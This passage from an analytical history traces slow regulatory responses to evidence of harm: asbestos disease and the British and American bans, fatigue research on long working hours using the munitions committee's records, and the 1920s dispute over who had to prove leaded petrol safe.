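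The link between asbestos and cancer was discovered separately. Doctors reported cases of lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and Germany made the disease grounds for compensation in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of Turner Brothers' workers in Rochdale. The company had requested the study, but its directors then tried to suppress it. Doll found that lung cancer was ten times as common as expected among those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years.

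In 1960 a team led by the pathologist J. C. Wagner described 47 patients from the asbestos mining areas of South Africa with mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer appeared about 40 years later on average. By 1964, when researchers from several countries met in New York, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. At that meeting Irving Selikoff reported that 339 of 392 American insulation workers with at least 20 years in the trade had asbestosis.

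Britain's next regulations, in 1969, set a limit for dust in factory air but took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that limit. The government tightened the limit in 1984, two years after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had contracted mesothelioma from a few months' work at a Yorkshire asbestos plant. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, and it took effect in 1999. The European Union also adopted a ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to apply it.

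### From two years to a hundred and one

| Starting date | Years to the rules of March 1932 | Years to the British ban of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 34 | 101 |
| Murray's evidence and the French report, 1906 | 26 | 93 |
| Cooke's first paper, 1924 | 8 | 75 |
| Start of Merewether's inquiry, March 1928 | 4 | 71 |
| Merewether and Price's report, March 1930 | just under 2 | 69 |
| Doll's study of lung cancer, 1955 | – | 44 |
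| Wagner's study of mesothelioma, 1960 | – | 39 |
| New York conference, 1964 | – | 35 |

Even the shortest lag depends on the dates chosen. It is one year if counted from 1930 to 1931, but workers waited nearly two years for the rules to apply.

The longest delay is measured from a warning about damaged lungs to a ban that governments defended mainly with evidence about cancer. Asbestosis and cancer are better treated as the subjects of two separate warnings. For asbestosis, the end date depends on whether the 1931 regulations were an effective limit. Bartrip points out that inspectors recorded 18 asbestosis deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while imports had grown more than sevenfold. This comparison overstates the regulations' effect, because people who died in 1957 had breathed in the dust years earlier, when the industry was smaller. Better evidence that the regulations worked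 comes from Doll, who found in 1955 that the disease was becoming less common among workers who had spent fewer years in pre-regulation conditions.

The regulations probably reduced asbestosis in the factories they covered. But they left out many workers who installed or removed asbestos, often in worse dust than factory workers faced, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. A lag of four to eight years seems fair for factory workers, but for insulation workers it was several decades. The lag for cancer was at least 20 years measured from the New York conference to the tighter limits of 1984, or 44 years from Doll's study to the ban.

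### The dispute over hindsight

Legge, who had seen the jagged particles under his microscope, wrote near the end of his life that "opportunities for discovery and prevention" had been badly missed. Gee and Greenberg open their chapter with this judgement. They argue that officials could have followed up the warnings of 1898 to 1906 with long-term surveys of workers' health and dust levels, using methods available at the time. Bartrip quotes the same sentence but stresses its opening, where Legge says he is looking back "in the light of present knowledge".

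Bartrip argues that before the late 1920s there was no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation. The inspectors' report for 1899 devoted fewer than six lines in 536 pages to asbestos. A standard book on dangerous trades, published in 1902, mentioned it once in 891 pages. Asbestosis developed slowly, doctors easily mistook it for tuberculosis, and workers who fell ill left the factory, so inspectors no longer saw them. The industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921, and judging by the deaths then known, several other materials looked more dangerous. Officials reading the reports at the time would have seen only a few lines on asbestos among many other hazards, which a historian searching for asbestos can now collect into a series of warnings.

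This is a good defence against the charge that officials ignored proof, but a weaker one against the charge that they failed to look for it. Murray's patient had identified one room and nine dead colleagues, and nobody checked his story. Merewether's inquiry, which settled the question for asbestosis, took two years and examined fewer than 400 people. The government could have afforded a similar inquiry in 1906. It did hold an inquiry in 1917, but never published the results. Officials therefore missed the chance to investigate cheaply before 1928, but it is unreasonable to blame them for not imposing a ban.

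Bartrip also says that nobody at the time complained of delay, and that Legge, by then an adviser to the Trades Union Congress, praised the Home Office for its speed. But any workers who had not heard of the hazard could hardly have complained, and when officials wanted to consult the workers' unions in 1931, they admitted that they did not know which unions those were.

His argument stops in the 1930s, and Gee and Greenberg's is strongest for the years after 1955, when the evidence on cancer was good and the industry was profitable enough to afford controls. One obstacle they describe is reassurance that nobody could refute at the time. Murray said in 1906 that factories had become less dusty and the disease was less likely to occur. Researchers at the 1964 conference said that factory controls might have eliminated the danger. Because the diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, the effects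 of current dust levels are always unknown, and by the time they are known, dust levels have usually fallen again.

Gee came across another version of the mistake in the 1980s, when he visited British asbestos factories as a union safety adviser. Workers told him about retired colleagues who had spent decades in the dust and still came to the annual pensioners' party, but these examples left out the colleagues who had died from the dust.

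### Easy to control, hard to know

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that seems to fit asbestos. While a technology is new, people can change or abandon it cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, equipment, habits and investments have made the technology slow and expensive to change or abandon, a condition called *lock-in*.

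The cancers fit Collingridge's dilemma well. Nobody had reason to suspect mesothelioma in 1900, and when Wagner published his findings in 1960, builders had already put asbestos into homes, ships and hospitals, where a ban on new asbestos would not remove it. Asbestosis fits less well, because Deane described harm to workers' lungs when the British industry was still small. People knew little at that stage partly because they had not investigated, and the dilemma is less of an excuse when people could easily have found out more.

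Asbestos became easier to replace over time. Legge thought in 1931 that it had no suitable alternative, and he was unlikely to be making excuses for industry, since he had resigned from the Factory Inspectorate because the government would not ban lead paint, which did have alternatives. Many American oil refineries were using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos. Gee and Greenberg blame their slow spread partly on asbestos cartels and partly on a price that left out the cost of illness and removal. Turner Brothers' profits reached almost £9 million in 1965, while the widows of workers with asbestosis received payments such as £1 a week.

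This fits the weak form of the claim, since the owners kept the profit and other people suffered most of the harm. But the companies eventually paid part of the cost. The American manufacturer Johns Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with asbestos claims, and in 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion. A former Johns Manville director argued that proper warnings and dust control would have saved lives and probably the shareholders' money too. Because asbestos diseases take decades to appear, managers could profit from a decision and leave their successors to pay for it.

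Lock-in is easier to see in the chlorine industry, where some plants rely on asbestos diaphragms. *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*, in Chemical Processing, reports that the chief executive of the American producer Olin warned the government in 2022 that a ban would make chlorine scarcer. He said Olin had already closed plants with a capacity of 865,000 tonnes a year and had no acceptable replacement for the asbestos in the others. Olin had an obvious interest in saying so, but its problem differed from that of a builder who could order another kind of insulation.

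A 1999 study by Heerings for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated the effects of the later delay in that country. It compared the actual ban, in 1993, with a hypothetical ban in 1965, when experts had widely accepted the evidence on mesothelioma. The Dutch authorities expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and costs of 67 billion guilders. Heerings estimated that the earlier ban would have prevented about 34,000, or 65 per cent, of these cases and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

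The estimate assumes that the Netherlands could have stopped using asbestos within about a year of the New York conference, before substitutes were available for every use. The savings that Gee and Greenberg report do not account for the price of those substitutes or any harm they might have caused. Greenpeace was not a neutral sponsor. Still, the figure would have to be far too high to change the conclusion, because even a tenth of it would be 3,400 people.

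### The American ban

The United States tried to ban asbestos nine years before Britain did. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical already on sale if it posed an "unreasonable risk", but the EPA had to weigh the costs and choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. It gave notice of an asbestos rule in 1979 and issued one in July 1989 that banned, in stages, all but the most essential uses.

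In October 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court later clarified that the agency could still ban old products, but only those that nobody in the country was making, importing or processing when it issued the rule (Environmental Law Reporter, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991).

In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) used the EPA's archives to argue that an asbestos ban could have passed the law's cost test, contrary to the usual explanation that the test made a ban impossible. The EPA put the cost of the 1989 rule at about $450 million and expected it to prevent 202 cancer cases by 2000. It refused to put a money value on a life and left out most people who did not work with asbestos. It also compared the ban only with doing nothing, not with milder measures such as warning labels. The judges criticised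 these choices and wrote that benefits without numbers were not a "trump card".

Rothschild redid the calculation with figures the EPA had in 1984. The agency had counted 2,279 worker deaths that a ban would prevent. It also had an estimate that asbestos would kill one city dweller in 100,000, which meant another 1,750 deaths among the roughly 175 million Americans living in cities. Including deaths from other asbestos diseases raised the total to about 4,400. At $3.7 million per life, the benefits came to nearly $7.5 billion, against costs of $5.8 billion.

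That result depends on the *discount rate*, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year it lies in the future. Rothschild used 3 per cent, at which a benefit of $1 million in 30 years counts as about $412,000 today. The White House budget office preferred 10 per cent, at which the same benefit counts as $57,000. At the higher rate, the benefits Rothschild estimated fall to $1.4 billion and the costs to $1.9 billion, so the benefits no longer cover the costs. Latency therefore delays the discovery of a hazard and also makes preventing the harm look less worthwhile on paper.

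The agency's own slowness further weakened its case. By 1989 manufacturers had stopped making several major asbestos products and new workplace standards were in force, so a ban would prevent fewer deaths. Rothschild calculates that preventing the 202 remaining cases was worth about $330 million. She calls this nearly comparable to the cost of the ban, but it is about a quarter less. She argues that counting other people at risk would have closed the gap, but her argument is more convincing for 1984 than for 1989.

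Courts have reasons to ask for such calculations. Nakayama (1992) cites a judge's complaint about $7.6 million and 150 staff-years spent to prevent one cancer death every 13 years. Rothschild agrees that the EPA should have examined milder measures. But she thinks the judges went too far when they suggested that a ban was lawful only if no other rule would be adequate, and when they accepted the industry's claim that substitutes might also cause cancer. The EPA never reissued the ban. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025), Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

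In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the United States, with staggered deadlines. Industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, and unions and health organisations challenged it as too weak. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped the plan three weeks later, as E&E News reported in *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*.

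The challenges went to the court that had struck down the first ban, and on 19 November 2026 it dismissed them all. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that a ruling in their favour would be likely to remedy. The rule is the first asbestos ban under the 1976 law to survive an appeal, according to Gelman (2026) in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, but it does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

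The judges did not decide whether the American ban on chrysotile was lawful, so it remains in force, 60 years after the New York conference. But a challenger who could prove an injury might still overturn such a rule. Two months earlier, another panel of the court had struck down the EPA's similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride, finding that the agency had exceeded its powers and lacked sufficient evidence, as the National Law Review explains in *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*.

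## Working hours: slow acceptance of a limit that cost little output

Companies that sold asbestos lost a product when it was banned, but employers had much less to lose from a limit on very long working hours, because exhausted people produced little in the extra time. The weak form of the claim therefore predicts that factories would adopt such a limit quickly. Yet after an engineering firm in Salford found that it could cut its working week from 53 hours to 48 without losing output, British industry took another 25 years to make 48 hours the norm.

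In the same period, employers were hearing that a different kind of research on work could get them more output from each hour. That research is a useful comparison because its main selling point was profit.

### Taylor's stopwatch

Frederick Winslow Taylor was an engineer at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. Around 1883 he began timing the machinists with a stopwatch, according to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor*. He thought they could easily double or triple their output but held back because they expected the company to cut the rate per piece if they produced more. Taylor's time study established the most efficient way to do a job and produced an instruction sheet that listed each step and its time to the second. Workers who met the new standard earned bonuses of 30 to 60 per cent or more.

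Time study was only part of what Taylor called *scientific management*. He also wanted managers to reorganise their factories so that planners would have the right tools and materials ready, and to give those planners much of the authority of foremen and department heads.

In 1898 Taylor moved to Bethlehem Steel, where about 500 men shovelled coal, ore and other materials. He found that they moved the most in a day when each load weighed 21.5 pounds, so the company bought small shovels for ore and large scoops for light coal. Three years later 140 men were doing the same work. Bethlehem's cost of handling materials had halved, even though the company paid the shovellers 60 per cent more and employed extra planners and instructors. Taylor also said he had raised the amount of pig iron a man loaded in a day from 12.5 tons to 47, but American Heritage calls his account of how he did it fanciful.

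Bethlehem's president dismissed Taylor in 1901. Taylor's insults to his colleagues probably contributed, but managers elsewhere also resisted adopting his whole system. For many years, all but a few refused to make the sweeping changes he considered as important as the stopwatch. Many bought quicker remedies from consultants whom one professor called "industrial patent medicine men".

Taylor became famous in November 1910, when the lawyer Louis Brandeis argued at a hearing on freight rates that scientific management could save American railways at least a million dollars a day. By 1914, 31 years after the first timings and 11 years after Taylor's first systematic account, *Shop Management*, firms in eighty industries were using the method to some degree, but it was still not widespread. This was slow for a method that could halve a cost, and most firms had adopted only part of it.

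### Research on tired workers

The Salford trial began in 1893. William Mather, a member of Parliament who ran the firm, kept wages the same and let the men have breakfast before they started work. The Spectator reported that output was as great as before and that the men were more punctual. Savings on gas, fuel, lubricants and wear to the machines exactly offset a loss of 0.4 per cent on wages. Other engineering firms in the north of England had been more cautious. According to *Physiological Basis of Labor*, an 1893 report, they agreed with their men to cut wages by half of the expected loss from an eight-hour day, but after a few months they found there was no loss.

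The government introduced the 48-hour week at Woolwich Arsenal and other state factories, and the Zeiss optical works in Germany cut its day from nine hours to eight. The economist John Pencavel (2014) writes in *The Productivity of Working Hours* that most private employers in Britain found reasons to doubt Mather's results.

In 1912 Josephine Goldmark, an American campaigner for labour reform, published *Fatigue and Efficiency*, which aimed to give laws on working hours a scientific basis. The British social investigator Bessie Hutchins welcomed it because reformers could now appeal to employers' interest in profit as well as their mercy. But according to Blayney's *Health & Efficiency*, fatigue research and trials of shorter hours had little effect on British industry before 1914.

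Frederic Lee, the physiologist who wrote the introduction to Goldmark's book, led an American Committee on Industrial Fatigue from 1917. *Physiological Science and Scientific Management in the Progressive Era* (Derickson, 1994) concludes that corporate managers found few practical uses for the committee's findings. Thomas Darlington, who came from the steel industry, told Lee to keep his report to eight pages because important businessmen would not read anything longer. One member said publicly that the committee was "not working to shorten hours".

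British research had more effect because the government was short of shells. At the start of the war it had suspended the rules on hours in munitions factories, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In September 1915, four months after the shortage became a national scandal, the Minister of Munitions, David Lloyd George, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee. The committee recommended in January 1916 that men work an average of no more than 65 to 67 hours a week and women a maximum of 60. In September 1916 the Home Office issued an order based on its advice.

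The committee soon had evidence for even shorter hours. One of its investigators, the Oxford physiologist Horace Vernon, had volunteered in a Birmingham munitions factory with a nominal week of 74.5 hours. In August 1916 he put the most productive week at 56 hours or less for men doing very heavy work, about 60 for moderately heavy work and 64 for light work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted these findings for American readers in *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917). In 1918 the committee concluded that its original limits were too high and that factories could shorten hours without losing output.

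The order came only a year after the committee was appointed, but the limit was designed to increase production. The committee measured fatigue by the fall in a worker's output, and Blayney quotes its statement that it had no objection in principle to any number of hours, "however long", if efficiency held up. He also cites research by the historians Antonia Ineson and Deborah Thom, who found that the committee helped managers play down the harm from TNT, a poisonous explosive, to keep up shell production. Concern for workers' health apparently led to quick action when it served output, but to much less when it threatened production.

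### What the munitions records show

Nearly a century later, Pencavel reanalysed the committee's records. His main data are 122 observations that Vernon collected at a large factory in the Midlands, mostly in 1916. They cover 100 women shaping the bodies of fuses, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men doing heavy work and 15 youths doing light work. Each observation gives a group's average hours and output for one week. The hours exclude meals and lost time, and range from 24 to 72.5.

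Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week, and much more slowly beyond that. Pencavel estimated the *elasticity*, the percentage change in output when hours increase by 1 per cent, at 1.002 below 49 hours and 0.172 at 49 hours or more. The second estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with no gain in output from the extra hours.

He also fitted a curve to the same weeks. If *h* is the number of hours beyond 49, the extra output is 126.1*h* − 4.53*h*², on an index that averages 6,341. The first term adds output at the same hourly rate as in shorter weeks, and the second subtracts a loss that grows as the week lengthens. On this curve, output peaks at about 63 hours and then falls.

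Suppose a worker finishes 1,000 parts in 50 hours. With an elasticity of 0.172, working 60 hours, or 1.2 times as long, would produce about 1,032 parts, since 1.2 raised to the power 0.172 is about 1.032. Using the curve also requires the output index at 49 hours, which is about 6,390 based on Pencavel's averages.

| Hours in the week | If every hour were equally productive | Using the elasticity | Using the curve |
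|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 parts | 1,000 parts | 1,000 parts |
| 60 | 1,200 parts | 1,032 parts | 1,110 parts |
| 70 | 1,400 parts | 1,060 parts | 1,081 parts |

The last ten hours add 28 parts by one method and subtract 29 by the other, both far below the 200 a manager might have expected.

Some of the apparent damage from long hours came from the loss of a day off. In weeks with the same total hours, output was about 10 per cent lower when people had worked on Sunday. Pencavel calculates that 48 hours spread over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven. When he accounts for Sundays separately, output peaks at 68 hours a week instead of 63.

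By the same estimates, however, cutting the week from 53 hours to 48, as Mather did, would reduce output by 3 to 8 per cent. Mather may have avoided this loss because he abolished work before breakfast, which Thomas Loveday, one of the committee's investigators, later found to be relatively unproductive.

### How far the threshold can be trusted

Pencavel chose 49 hours as his threshold partly because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war. He tried other thresholds and found that 49 fitted best, but 122 observations from one factory cannot establish a general rule, and few of them are from weeks longer than 63 hours. Wartime conditions may also have affected the results, since the law banned strikes and restricted workers' freedom to change jobs, and patriotism may have kept tired people going. Anyone too ill to work was missing from the output figures, which probably makes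 long hours look less harmful than they were.

Another set of records in the same study shows no clear threshold. It covers 43 women doing what the investigator considered the hardest operation in shell-making. Most worked less than 49 hours, but a quarter worked 58 or more, and output was roughly proportional to hours throughout. The comparison is between different women, though, and the strongest may have worked longest.

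Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working Hours and Productivity*, had better data for isolating the effect of hours. They followed 332 agents at a Dutch call centre, where a central schedule based on expected demand set each person's hours. They could therefore compare the same agent's long and short days. When agents worked 10 per cent longer, they answered about 9 per cent more calls, and call quality improved slightly.

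The Dutch study found no threshold. But most of the agents worked part-time, and the longest week was about 43 hours, according to *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* (2026), in which the scheduling company Soon compares the two studies. The Dutch results suggest that fatigue can begin well before 49 hours, but they cannot show what happens beyond that point.

### Why employers kept long hours

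Ignorance is the simplest explanation. The Hospital's *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue* (1917) reported that when the munitions committee questioned people with experience of industry, hardly any could support their views with exact data. The economist John Hicks thought it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could shorten hours and maintain output. This is plausible, because firms neglect other profitable practices too.

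But many factories already had the figures they needed, because they paid by the piece and recorded each worker's output to calculate wages. The committee's investigators took their data from these wage sheets, and an employer could have compared long weeks with short ones by doing some clerical work. Vernon was less forgiving than Hicks, and wrote that munitions employers had often acted against well-supported evidence from earlier investigations. Employers who already believed in shorter hours did not always wait for measurements. The managers of the Dutch call centre preferred to offer part-time contracts because they expected full-time agents to be less productive, though they had never checked. The assumption that long hours meant high output seems to have mattered more than the lack of data.

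Employers also had fixed costs to cover. *The Case for the Eight Hours Day*, an 1895 book review in The Hospital, reported that factory owners who had bought expensive machines hated to see them idle. If a machine costs the same to own whether it runs for 50 hours or 60, the longer week in the example above spreads that cost over 3 to 11 per cent more parts. That could make a 60-hour week profitable even though the worker produces less per hour. Fixed costs are a poor reason for a 70-hour week, because the curve shows output falling by then.

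A factory could also keep its machines running with shifts, which the munitions committee much preferred to overtime. But shifts require more workers, and each worker brings costs, such as recruitment, that do not depend on hours. Delmez and Vandenberghe, in *Long Working Hours Make Us Less Productive but Also Less Costly*, estimate that such costs make up about 20 per cent of labour costs in Belgian firms, and tentatively conclude that they give employers an incentive to lengthen hours even when productivity suffers. Victorian employers would have had the same incentive, though fixed costs may have been a different share of their labour costs.

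Working hours were a sensitive subject for reasons beyond fixed costs. An employer could accept that tired people work slowly and still not want a union, an inspector or a physiologist to decide when the factory closed. Darlington warned Lee's committee not to plan any research at U.S. Steel, because the company objected to trade unions in its plants. *Topics of Public Interest* (1916) summarised an argument by the economist William Gordon Jamison that the demand for an eight-hour day was really a demand for more overtime pay. Even Mather, who recommended 48 hours, opposed a law to require them.

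The dispute over control also affected how people interpreted the evidence. Taylor saw slow work as deliberate "soldiering" that managers should eliminate. The munitions committee thought the same behaviour might be an unconscious defence against excessive hours, and that under a bad timetable some slacking could increase output. Before the war, an employer who saw production fall late in the day could have blamed either fatigue or defiance. The remedy for defiance was closer supervision, which left the employer in charge.

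Concern about control also helps explain what happened to Taylor's system. Managers could adopt the stopwatch and a bonus scheme without giving up authority, but the full system transferred decisions to planners. Workers objected to the stopwatch, and moulders at the army's arsenal in Watertown, Massachusetts, walked out when managers tried to time them. Taylor's system and limits on hours both met resistance from the people whose control they reduced. Employers could impose parts of the system on their workers, but nobody inside a private firm could make its owner shorten the working week.

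By autumn 1919 most western European countries had passed some form of eight-hour law, while Britain, Italy and the United States reached a 48-hour standard through collective agreements. Pencavel says the munitions studies influenced decisions to reduce hours, but it took bargaining and legislation to make shorter hours general. The war had also made governments more willing to intervene and weakened the old argument that nobody had any data. Britain's chief factory inspector soon reported better timekeeping and less absence through sickness, according to *Healthier Factories* (1920).

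Employers who doubted the case for a 48-hour week had a better argument than those who defended a 70-hour week. Mather's trial lasted only a year and was in a single firm during a depression, when men had particular reason to work hard to keep their jobs. Later evidence included some striking successes. *Health in War Industries* (1919) describes a factory where output rose by 8 per cent after it cut more than ten hours from the week. The committee also said it knew of no employer who had tried shorter hours and wanted to go back, but the firms that volunteered were probably those with the most to gain.

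The evidence was still incomplete during the Second World War. In July 1944 the government minister Clement Attlee told Parliament that research had "firmly established" upper limits of 60 to 65 hours a week for men and 55 to 60 for women in manual work, except in brief emergencies. He added that researchers had not yet settled whether cutting hours below those limits increased output further (Hansard, 1944). This uncertainty can excuse some of the delay in accepting 48 hours, but not the weeks of 70 hours or more worked in munitions factories in 1915. Even so, by 1944 the 48-hour week had been standard for a quarter of a century.

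## Leaded petrol: who had to prove harm or safety

An employer could test a shorter week by trying one and measuring output. Motorists could test leaded petrol just as easily, by driving up a steep hill and checking whether it stopped the engine knocking. But they couldn't tell whether the lead in the exhaust was harming people in the street, so it mattered a great deal who had to prove harm or safety. In 1925 American companies argued that they should be free to sell leaded petrol until somebody showed it was harmful, while several doctors wanted proof of safety first. The companies won, and the federal government set no limit on lead in petrol until the 1970s.

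### A cheap cure for engine knock

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air and then ignites it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work from the same fuel, but in the engines of the time it also caused *knock*, in which the mixture burned 60 or 70 times as fast as normal, made a knocking noise and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, explained the problem at the meeting recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He said cars were using only about 5 per cent of the energy in their petrol.

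On 9 December 1921 Kettering's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped a gallon of petrol from knocking. Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that other additives also worked and at least one was technically better, but treating a gallon with tetraethyl lead cost only a penny. Thomas Midgley, who led the search, calculated in 1923 that General Motors could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year. Leaded petrol went on sale that February as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead. In 1924 General Motors and its partners, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey, set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it.

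The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). One of the service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for the data. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, wrote to DuPont, and Midgley replied that the companies had thought seriously about the question but had no experimental data.

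General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. By late summer 1924 the contract required the Bureau to submit its papers for the Ethyl Corporation's approval before publishing them.

### Deaths at the plants

In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's new tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of severe poisoning. Men had already died at the General Motors works in Dayton and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called the House of Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Speakers at the 1925 conference put the total at 11 to 15 deaths, while Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to at least 19.

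Midgley blamed the workers for being careless. At a press conference he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead to show that it was safe, although he had recently taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. The danger had killed men within days, and officials in New York City, Philadelphia and many other cities and states quickly banned leaded petrol anyway. New York's ban lasted more than three years.

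The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings as the last of the five Bayway victims died, and called the danger to the public remote. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the investigators had ventilated the test animals' cages well and had not let lead dust build up.

The companies suspended sales in May 1925. Rosner and Markowitz say they announced the suspension at the end of the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) dates it to 5 May. The conference transcript supports the earlier date, because one speaker asked for a thorough investigation before the companies put tetraethyl lead back on the market.

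### Kehoe's rule

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming opened the conference by admitting that no federal law allowed him to stop the trade in tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, replied that the government would have had full authority if petrol were a food.

Henderson had estimated that exhaust from leaded petrol would contain up to 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide. He had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about 1 part in 10,000. A man who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of that air in ten hours would take in almost half a litre of carbon monoxide, and with it roughly half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning eventually. His own figure was an upper limit, because some of the lead would stay in the exhaust pipe, but garage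 workers would inhale much more than people in the street.

In an April 1925 speech quoted in Mielke (2018), *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop slowly and "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He had made a less accurate forecast the previous autumn, when he told reporters that a single faulty car on Fifth Avenue might cause mania in passers-by.

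Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist at the University of Cincinnati, spoke for the industry. General Motors had hired him to investigate the poisonings in Dayton. He promised that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol immediately if anyone showed that it was an "actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable material because of opinions. The historian Alan Loeb later gave the name *Kehoe's rule* to the position that use may continue until someone shows harm. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and wanted the decision to rest on facts instead of fears.

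Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted the burden of proof reversed. He calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country every year, and he thought somebody should first prove that this was not poisonous. Hamilton had just published a similar argument.

Kehoe's position looked more reasonable then than it does now. Most of the public health experts agreed that a ban needed stronger evidence, and the president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics gave no grounds for one. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department argued that if leaded petrol were dangerous, 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings among the public. The public did not know that he was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. A navy commander reported that he had leaned into the exhaust of an aeroplane during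 a ten-hour flight and felt no ill effects. His experience was evidence against sudden poisoning, but not against harm from lead accumulating in the body over years.

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven independent experts and pay them from public funds. They examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, drivers and garage workers who did not, and men from factories known to be full of lead dust. In January 1926, after seven months, they reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled sale and use.

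The drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years, which the experts knew was too short. They warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research, but the money never came. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for further studies because there was no evidence of immediate danger, and the Public Health Service followed his advice.

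### One funder and one laboratory

Kehoe's rule required critics to supply the evidence, and the 1926 decision left the companies to pay for it. Kettering set up a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and others, and made Kehoe its director. Kehoe also became Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him a dollar a year and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, says industry was almost the only source of money for lead research for the next 50 years, and that most of it went to Kehoe.

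Nriagu, drawing on Loeb, points out that the arrangement protected the Ethyl Corporation whether or not leaded petrol was safe. If it was safe, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was dangerous, the public would bear the harm during the long time it would take to prove this. Kehoe's promise to stop sales had no legal force, and neither he nor anyone else had defined how much evidence of harm would be enough.

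Kehoe's main scientific claim, that lead occurs naturally in the human body, depended on comparing exposed people or animals with unexposed *control groups*. At the 1925 conference he admitted that lead had contaminated his control guinea pigs because someone had stored used tetraethyl lead cans in the same room, and that this had completely spoiled the experiment.

He also found lead in men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had sold leaded petrol. He said the result surprised him as much as anyone. Aub objected that normal people had no lead in their urine or faeces. Aub had found lead in the bones of only seven of 26 people who had lost a limb, and most of those seven had been exposed to lead at work or elsewhere.

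Kehoe compared the men who handled tetraethyl lead in Dayton with controls who worked at the same plant. When critics said that the controls were contaminated too, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers. He also found lead in their dishes but dismissed this as unimportant, although Mexican tableware is a well-known source of lead.

A control group that has also been exposed to lead can hide a large effect. Suppose people naturally carry 1 unit of lead, ordinary workers at a lead plant carry 100 and those who handle tetraethyl lead carry 150. A researcher who compares only the two groups of workers will find an increase of 50 per cent and may take 100 as the normal level, even though both groups carry at least 100 times the natural amount.

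Kehoe was probably right that ordinary Americans carried lead, and Aub's methods were probably too crude to find it. But Kehoe wrongly concluded that something so common must be natural and therefore harmless. Funding does not fully explain this mistake, since other laboratories had the same contamination. Kehoe also seems to have believed his own results, which distinguishes his work from simple manufactured doubt. But because one laboratory dominated the field, few researchers could check him.

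### Patterson's clean room

The correction came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was measuring lead in rocks to date the Earth. He found far more lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. To remove the contamination, he filtered the laboratory's air, purified its water and made his staff wear gowns and masks.

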